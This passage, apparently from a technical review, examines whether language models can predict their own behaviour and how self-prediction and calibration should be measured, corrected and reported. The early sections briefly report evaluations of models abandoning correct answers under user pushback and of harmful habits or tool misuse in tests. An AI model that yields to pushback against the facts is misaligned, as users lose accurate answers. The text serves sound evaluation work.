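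Some evidence points the other way. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what the other models' average could explain, self-predictions from the test items still had a correlation of +0.12 with behavior (95% interval +0.05 to +0.20). The correlation was +0.21 for giving in to pushback. The remaining correlation could come from self-knowledge or from a more careful reading of the test items than the other models' average reflects.

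Asking models about themselves did clearly change the level of their answers. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, though they had predicted in advance that self-predictions would be too low. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting themselves from a description. Their estimated advantage was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate advantage is still possible.

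A generic forecast is good enough for deciding which situations to test first, though the measured behavior of similar models probably provides a better one than the model's own account. But the average behavior of other models can't reveal a harmful habit that only this model has acquired. Self-prediction could reveal such a habit only if the model had knowledge specific to itself, and this study found little evidence of that.

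### Where models predict themselves better than others do

Binder and colleagues found that a model can predict its own behavior better than another model trained on that behavior can. After training, Llama 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o trained on the same examples of Llama's behavior reached 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted it with 36.6%. Since each model was better at predicting itself, a difference in general ability can't explain both results. In a separate test with more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

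In another experiment, training GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its behavior. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorized facts about itself during the earlier training, its predictions should have matched the old behavior better.

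The advantage of self-prediction disappeared for a behavior like the one in Blandfort and Pawar's pushback test. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o predicted Llama's response with 76.5% accuracy. Llama's predictions were therefore informative, but they didn't show that it had privileged access to its own behavior.

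Zeng and colleagues also found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own behavior. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could, but Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage in predicting how often edits would change their own answers.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report that models without any special training were better on average at predicting themselves than other models were at predicting them (p = 0.021). The p-value suggests that the difference isn't due to chance, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is. The four tasks asked a model to predict a given word of its next output, predict what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning, identify which of five similar questions produced one of its responses, and guess a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself.

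The paper's scores suggest that the advantage of self-prediction is small and limited to some tasks. Self-prediction averages 54.6% on the word task and 68.7% on the dilemmas, while the ten listed models average 52.3% and 62.5%. On the other two tasks, the self-prediction average is lower, at 39.1% against 43.4% and 94.4% against 95.3%. If the listed scores show how well each model predicts the others, the advantage comes entirely from the word task and the dilemmas.

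For the dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues also compare GPT-5.2's predictions with the answers it gives without reasoning. The predictions were closer than those answers to the choices it makes after reasoning, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. But a prediction can get closer just by being less certain. Suppose the model chooses option A in 70% of runs after reasoning. If it chooses A in 99% of runs without reasoning, the divergence is 0.78 nats, while a constant 50–50 prediction has a divergence of only 0.08 nats. Comparing GPT-5.2's predictions with a constant predictor's would show whether it could anticipate its choice in individual dilemmas.

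Different tasks may explain much of the disagreement between studies. Binder and colleagues and Naphade and colleagues both picked tasks on which models give different answers, so there was more model-specific behavior to predict. Many of their questions also concern the first few words of an answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might internally work out what it would say and then report the property it was asked about, which would be much harder for long outputs. Consistent with this, their models failed to beat the mode baseline at predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of the main character in a story they would write.

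But having more model-specific behavior to predict isn't enough. On the airline test, where nearly all the predictable variation was specific to the model, self-predictions from the test items had a correlation of only +0.11. That test has seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of a long conversation, so it can't rule out self-knowledge about simpler behavior.

Training may also matter. Binder and colleagues' untrained models at best barely beat the mode baseline, which is consistent with the weak self-predictions that Blandfort and Pawar found. Training on individual prompts made Blandfort and Pawar's models better at predicting their responses to such prompts, but not at predicting how often they would show a behavior across a range of situations.

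## Estimating and reporting the measures

Reliability and resolution have exact definitions, but evaluators can only estimate them from a limited number of cases, often after sorting the predictions into bins. The estimates depend on the bins, the size of the test and the mix of tasks, so two evaluators can publish quite different numbers for the same model.

### What bins do to the numbers

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew three reliability diagrams of the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width, and the diagrams look very different. The choice of bins also changes numerical measures. When Merkle and Hartman doubled their bin width from 0.05 to 0.1, miscalibration and resolution both fell by about 0.02. In the Qwen2.5 study by Ghosh and colleagues, using 15 bins gives verbal confidence a clearly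 lower ECE than the internal probe, but with 10 bins the two are almost equal (0.033 against 0.034).

Models mostly output round numbers, which often fall on the edge between two bins. An evaluator may group the 90% predictions with the 85% ones or the 95% ones, depending on which bin includes the edge.

Errors can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose a model states 81% confidence in half of its answers, of which 70% are right, and 89% in the other half, which are all right. A single bin from 80% to 90% has an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 85%, so ECE, reliability and resolution are all zero. If each stated value is its own group, reliability is 0.0121 and resolution is 0.0225.

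The binned components no longer add up to the Brier score, either. The missing term is the average over the bins of

$$\operatorname{Var}(p) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(p,y)$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ the outcome. In the example this is 0.0016 − 0.0120 = −0.0104. The binned components give 0.1275, while the actual Brier score is 0.1171. The mismatch can be small, as in Siegert's analysis of ten years of temperature forecasts for Dresden, where the components add up to 0.0875 and the Brier score is 0.0868. If an evaluator calculates the components as differences between scores, the extra term becomes part of reliability, but Siegert notes that Stephenson and colleagues proposed adding it to resolution. The same forecasts can therefore have two different published resolutions.

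Evaluators can often avoid the problem by not binning. If a model uses only a dozen different percentages, each percentage can be its own group, as in Murphy's original identity.

### Small samples make predictions look informative

When an evaluator sorts $N$ cases into $K$ groups, predictions that contain no information still show an average resolution of about $(K-1)/N$ times the uncertainty. For 200 answers in ten groups, with 70% of the answers right, that is 0.009, or 4.5% of the uncertainty. With 5,000 answers, it would be 0.0004.

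If the predictions do carry information, the average error in estimated resolution is roughly

$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_k f_k(1-f_k) - \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})\Bigr]$$

where $f_k$ is the true frequency in group $k$. The error is usually positive, but it turns negative when there are few groups and each is nearly all right or all wrong. This is why Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias‐corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, say that the standard method may overestimate or underestimate resolution. It always overestimates reliability, on average by $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k f_k(1-f_k)$, and slightly underestimates uncertainty.

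ECE overestimates miscalibration more because it doesn't square the gaps. If the 200 predictions are all close to 70% and perfectly calibrated, ECE averages about 0.08 with ten groups. A model that states exactly 70% every time has only one group, and its ECE averages about 0.03. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* warns that the size of the overestimate can differ between models. On small tests, this difference gives the constant predictor another advantage. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) suggests reading the E in ECE as "estimated" instead of "expected", and warns that an inaccurate estimator may lead people to choose the wrong model.

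Wider bins reduce this error but hide more of the differences between predictions. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives a number of bins that balances the two errors, both for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of cases. Dimitriadis and colleagues find that for bins with equal numbers of cases, the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size. Using the cube root itself gives about 6 bins for 200 cases and 10 for 1,000.

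### Correcting the components

Ferro and Fricker's correction estimates the chance variation within each group and subtracts it. With $n_k$ for the number of cases in group $k$ and $f_k$ now for the observed frequency, let

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n_k>1} \frac{n_k\,f_k(1-f_k)}{n_k-1}, \qquad u = \frac{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}{N-1}$$

The corrected components are

$$\text{REL}' = \text{REL}-c, \qquad \text{RES}' = \text{RES}-c+u, \qquad \text{UNC}' = \text{UNC}+u$$

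They still add up to the same total. For the 200 uninformative predictions, the corrected resolution is close to zero on average.

Siegert tested the correction on 100 simulated data sets of 250 forecasts each, where the true resolution was 0.029. On average, the standard estimate was too high by 0.0032 and the corrected one was too low by 0.0003. But both estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across data sets. At this sample size, random error is larger than the bias, so reporting an interval is more important than correcting the bias.

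Corrected values can be slightly negative, which only means that the data show no miscalibration or no resolution. The correction has no effect on groups with a single case, because one outcome gives no information about variation. If every prediction is different, $c$ is zero and the estimated resolution stays at its maximum. Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition can be unbiased.

Similar corrections exist for calibration error. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends them for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests that use the uncorrected error reject well-calibrated models too often. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a recalibration curve on separate data. For the absolute error, the curve only has to show correctly whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each point. Where it gets the direction wrong, the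 resulting error is proportional to the miscalibration at that point, so mistakes have little effect where the model is nearly calibrated.

### Letting the data choose the groups

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose CORP, a method that doesn't require choosing bins. It assumes that the frequency of right answers never falls as confidence rises, and merges neighboring groups wherever the data violate this. Suppose a model gives confidences of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on 20 answers each and gets 8, 12, 10, 14 and 18 right. The observed frequencies are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The second and third are in the wrong order, so CORP merges those two groups into one group of 40 answers with a frequency of 0.55. The frequencies after merging are the recalibrated predictions, and Siegert's differences between scores then give the components.

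CORP's components add up exactly and are never negative. They equal Murphy's when the observed frequencies never decrease as the predicted probability rises. CORP also assigns no resolution to predictions that point in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, Murphy's resolution stayed at 0.06 when predictor B's two probabilities were swapped. CORP merges the two groups and reports a resolution of zero.

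The Niamey forecasts are a real example, with an uncertainty of 0.244, which is also the Brier score of always forecasting the base rate. Forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts have a resolution of 0.044 but a reliability term of 0.066, so their Brier score is worse, at 0.266. Like predictor D, they sort the days fairly well, but their probabilities are inaccurate. A simple reference forecast has a lower resolution, 0.032, but a better Brier score, 0.234.

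CORP doesn't remove the small-sample problem, because it fits the recalibration to the same cases that it evaluates. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) accepts this for diagnosis but notes that evaluating a recalibrated model requires independent data. For $N$ uninformative predictions that are all different, the average resolution under CORP is

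$$\frac{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}{N-1}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

With 200 cases and a base rate of 70%, this is 0.005, about half of what ten fixed groups produce.

### Permutation tests and bootstraps

A permutation test shows whether an estimated resolution is higher than chance alone would explain. The evaluator shuffles the outcomes among the predictions and recalculates the resolution, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a resolution at least as high as the real one. For 200 cases in ten groups at a base rate of 70%, about 5% of shuffles exceed 0.018, so a real resolution of 0.01 would usually go unnoticed. With two groups, the 5% threshold is only 0.004.

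The number of shuffles also matters because it limits how small the p-value can be. Ghosh and colleagues required their internal probes to beat 20 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 5%.

Evaluators usually compute intervals with a bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original cases, with replacement, and recalculate the measure. They repeat this many times and take the range that covers 95% of the results. This interval can't be used to test for resolution, because Murphy's resolution can't be negative and its interval will almost always lie above zero, even for random predictions. Resampling also adds a second round of chance variation, which pushes ECE and the components up. Ghosh and colleagues' interval for the pooled ECE of verbal confidence is lopsided in this way, running from 0.024 to 0.061 around an estimate of 0.036. The difference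 between the model's Brier score and the base-rate predictor's can be negative, so a bootstrap interval for that difference is a fair test.

The usual formulas and tests assume independent cases. This fails when the evaluator runs each prompt several times or uses several paraphrases of it. Suppose a test has 100 prompts with 10 runs each, and outcomes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8. The 1,000 runs contain only about as much information on the base rate as

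$$\frac{1000}{1+9\times 0.8} \approx 122$$

independent cases. The standard error of a 70% base rate is then 4.1 percentage points instead of 1.4. The evaluator should therefore resample whole prompts, each with all its runs, and should keep runs of the same prompt together when shuffling outcomes.

To compare two models, the evaluator should resample the same prompts for both and calculate an interval for the difference. In Merkle and Hartman's forecasting data, the 90% intervals for the resolution of two systems overlap widely, but the interval for their difference excludes zero because the estimates rise and fall together.

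### Pooled and within-task resolution

Suppose a test combines two equally large tasks, and a model gets 90% of answers right on one and 50% on the other. The model knows these averages and nothing else, so it states 90% on every question of the first task and 50% on every question of the second. The pooled base rate is 70%, and the pooled resolution is

$$0.5\,(0.9-0.7)^2 + 0.5\,(0.5-0.7)^2 = 0.04$$

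Within either task, every prediction is the same and the resolution is zero. In general, if the evaluator groups the cases by task as well as by stated confidence,

$$\text{RES} = \sum_t v_t(\bar{y}_t-\bar{y})^2 + \sum_t v_t\,\text{RES}_t$$

where $v_t$ is the share of cases in task $t$, $\bar{y}_t$ its base rate and $\text{RES}_t$ the resolution within it. The first sum is resolution between tasks.

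Resolution between tasks and resolution within tasks can both be useful. A company that routes questions to different systems benefits from knowing that a model is weak on one kind of task, but a user who works on only one of the tasks learns nothing from the example model's confidence. The reference predictor should therefore match the purpose of the evaluation. The example model, with a Brier score of 0.17, has a skill of 0.19 against the pooled base rate but zero against a predictor that states each task's own base rate. To test for resolution within tasks, an evaluator can shuffle outcomes only among cases from the same task.

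Pooling matters most when tasks differ widely in difficulty. On the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, o3-mini's accuracy ranged from 5.2% in the humanities to 18.6% in mathematics, with an overall average of 13.4%. These subject averages would account for less than 4% of the uncertainty.

Pooling different behaviors is harder to justify. Merkle and Hartman note that a base rate over unrelated kinds of events has no substantive meaning. If a test combines refusals with cases of tool misuse, the pooled rate depends mostly on how many prompts of each kind the evaluator happened to include. Such tests need separate results for each behavior. Any average across behaviors should use explicitly stated weights, or the task with the most prompts will dominate.

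### What benchmarks and developers publish

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine model reports and found calibration results in none of them, although the earlier GPT-4 report included some. They propose that every benchmark result and every major leaderboard include a calibration score, and that reviewers treat its absence as a methodological flaw. This would take little extra work, since the usual measures need only a confidence and a correctness judgment for each answer.

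*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) already reports such a score. It prompts each model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and reports the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error next to accuracy. This error is the square root of the reliability term. For a model that always states the same confidence, it is the distance between that confidence and the model's accuracy. The table compares some results from the benchmark's release in early 2025 with the scores the same models would have got by giving a constant confidence.

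| Model | Accuracy | Published calibration error | Error if it always stated 0% | Error if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% | 4.1% | 0% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 8.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 8.5% | 73% | 8.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini (text only) | 13.4% | 80% | 13.4% | 0% |

(If the calculation splits identical confidences into several bins, chance slightly raises the calibration error of the constant scores.) A developer could therefore have turned the worst calibration error in the table into an excellent one by adding "Confidence: 0%" to every answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a related criticism. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% has zero calibration error, while a model that is always right and states 0% has the highest possible error.

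The published errors show that these models were badly overconfident. Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, so the Brier score is at least as large as the reliability term. GPT-4o's Brier score is therefore at least about 0.79, compared with 0.026 for the base-rate predictor. But a much lower error in a newer model doesn't by itself show whether the model has learned to recognize its wrong answers or has just become less confident in all its answers.

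The way the questions were selected also raises the errors. Phan and colleagues accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. Suppose a model is 30% confident on each of 1,000 candidate questions and gets 300 right. After the filter removes those 300, the model is still 30% confident on the rest but gets none of them right. DeepSeek-R1 was not one of the filtering models and still had an error of 73%, so selection against a model's own answers can't be the whole explanation, although models tend to fail the same questions.

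Missing confidences and wrong answer keys also affect the score. The grading instructions count a missing confidence as 100%. A model with 13.4% accuracy that states 13.4% confidence, but omits it on a random tenth of the questions, would get an RMS error of 27% instead of zero. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as correct, repaired 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. On questions with a faulty statement or key, repairs raised average accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. A wrong key makes a confident right answer look like a confident mistake. If 10% of the keys in predictor B's test were wrong and marked any right answer as wrong, its measured resolution would fall from 0.060 to 0.049, and its reliability term would rise from 0 to 0.0055.

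In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) test 24 models on 15 proof tasks and report calibration for one of the tasks. They give ECE and the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and conclude that widespread overconfidence makes simple confidence thresholds unreliable. This applies to thresholds that take stated confidence at face value, but a threshold chosen from past results needs resolution but not calibration.

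Ghosh and colleagues come closer to a full report. They give the base rate, ECE under two binnings, all three components of the Brier score and the exact confidence formats. They also report the number of questions each pooled result covers, which ranges from 1,166 to 2,451 depending on the signal.

### A reporting standard

A published check of self-predictions should include the following:

1. The base rate and the number of cases, for each task and overall, and the number of separate prompts if there are several runs per prompt. Readers need these to calculate the uncertainty and judge what chance could produce.
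2. How often the model stated each confidence. This shows immediately whether the model nearly always says the same thing.
3. A reliability diagram with the number of cases at each point, or a table of counts and hits, which lets readers regroup the predictions themselves.
4. Reliability, resolution and uncertainty, both pooled and within tasks, with the grouping and any correction for bias. A single calibration error can't distinguish a constant predictor from an informative one.
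5. The Brier score of the original, unbinned predictions and its skill over the base-rate predictor. These combine calibration and resolution without depending on bins.
6. For predicted categories, Goodman and Kruskal's tau and the skill over the mode baseline, plus AUROC on hits if the model also states a confidence. Otherwise, an informative category with a constant confidence would look uninformative.
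7. Intervals from resampling whole prompts, because repeated runs make ordinary intervals too narrow.
8. The exact elicitation prompt, whether the model had already answered, and whether the confidence came from its text or its token probabilities. Small changes in wording can change the stated confidence a great deal.
9. Any recalibration, the data used for it, and the scores before and after. Recalibrating on the test cases makes almost any signal look calibrated.
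10. The number of missing or unreadable predictions, how the evaluator scored them, and the results without them.

Most of this fits in one table and one diagram. Publishing a file with the prompt, task, prediction and outcome for every case would let others calculate the rest.

### A pass rule with two conditions

Some users need a yes-or-no verdict. A reasonable rule is that a model passes if:

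1. the upper end of the 95% interval for its reliability term is no higher than 0.01;
2. the lower end of the 95% interval for its improvement over the base-rate predictor's Brier score is above zero.

A reliability term of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points between confidence and frequency. Evaluators should use their judgment to set this figure before they see the results, and set it lower where mistakes do serious harm. The second condition uses the total score to avoid rewarding invented variation, and requires the whole interval to be above zero to avoid rewarding a lucky gamble. If the test combines several tasks and users care about individual answers, the reference should be each task's own base rate. If the model predicts only categories, the skill over the mode baseline can replace the Brier improvement, and the first condition doesn't apply.

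The table applies the rule to the four predictors from the earlier example, with 1,000 independent questions and 700 right answers.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (number of cases) | 70% (1,000) | 90% (600), 40% (400) | 99% (600), 50% (400) | 99% (600), 80% (400) |
| Observed frequency | 0.70 | 0.90, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.40 |
| Reliability (upper end of interval) | 0 (0.001) | 0 (0.001) | 0.009 (0.013) | 0.069 (0.084) |
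| Resolution | 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.150 | 0.159 | 0.219 |
| Improvement over the base rate (interval) | 0 (−0.001 to 0) | 0.060 (0.047 to 0.073) | 0.051 (0.040 to 0.063) | −0.009 (−0.019 to 0.001) |
| Skill | 0 | 0.29 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Calibration condition | met | met | not met | not met |
| Improvement condition | not met | met | met | not met |

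Only B passes. With groups this large, Ferro and Fricker's correction changes no component by more than 0.0004. C's reliability term is below the limit, but with 1,000 cases, a value of 0.013 can't be ruled out. It would take about 16,000 cases to bring the upper end of the interval down to 0.01. D fails both conditions. Recalibration could fix D but could not help A.

### When the test can't show resolution

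Suppose a model refuses 2 of 200 requests. The uncertainty is only 0.0099, which is the most that any predictor can improve on the base rate. About 13% of bootstrap samples will contain neither refusal. In those samples the base-rate predictor is perfect, so the interval for the improvement includes zero even for a model that predicted both refusals with certainty. A perfect predictor needs at least four refusals to meet the second condition, and an imperfect one needs many more.

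The evaluator should then report that the test couldn't assess resolution, not that the model passed or failed. The evaluator can still report the base rate with an interval and whether the stated probabilities are consistent with it. If a model refuses none of 200 independent requests and predicts a 0% chance of refusal each time, its predictions are right on this test, but the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

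The same verdict is appropriate if outcomes vary but are equally unpredictable on every prompt, which the evaluator can detect by running the same prompts repeatedly. In either case, the evaluator can look for prompts on which the behavior does vary. Before running the new test, the evaluator can check whether it can detect resolution by simulating a predictor that uses each prompt's measured rate as its prediction, provided that the rates come from runs that the test doesn't use.
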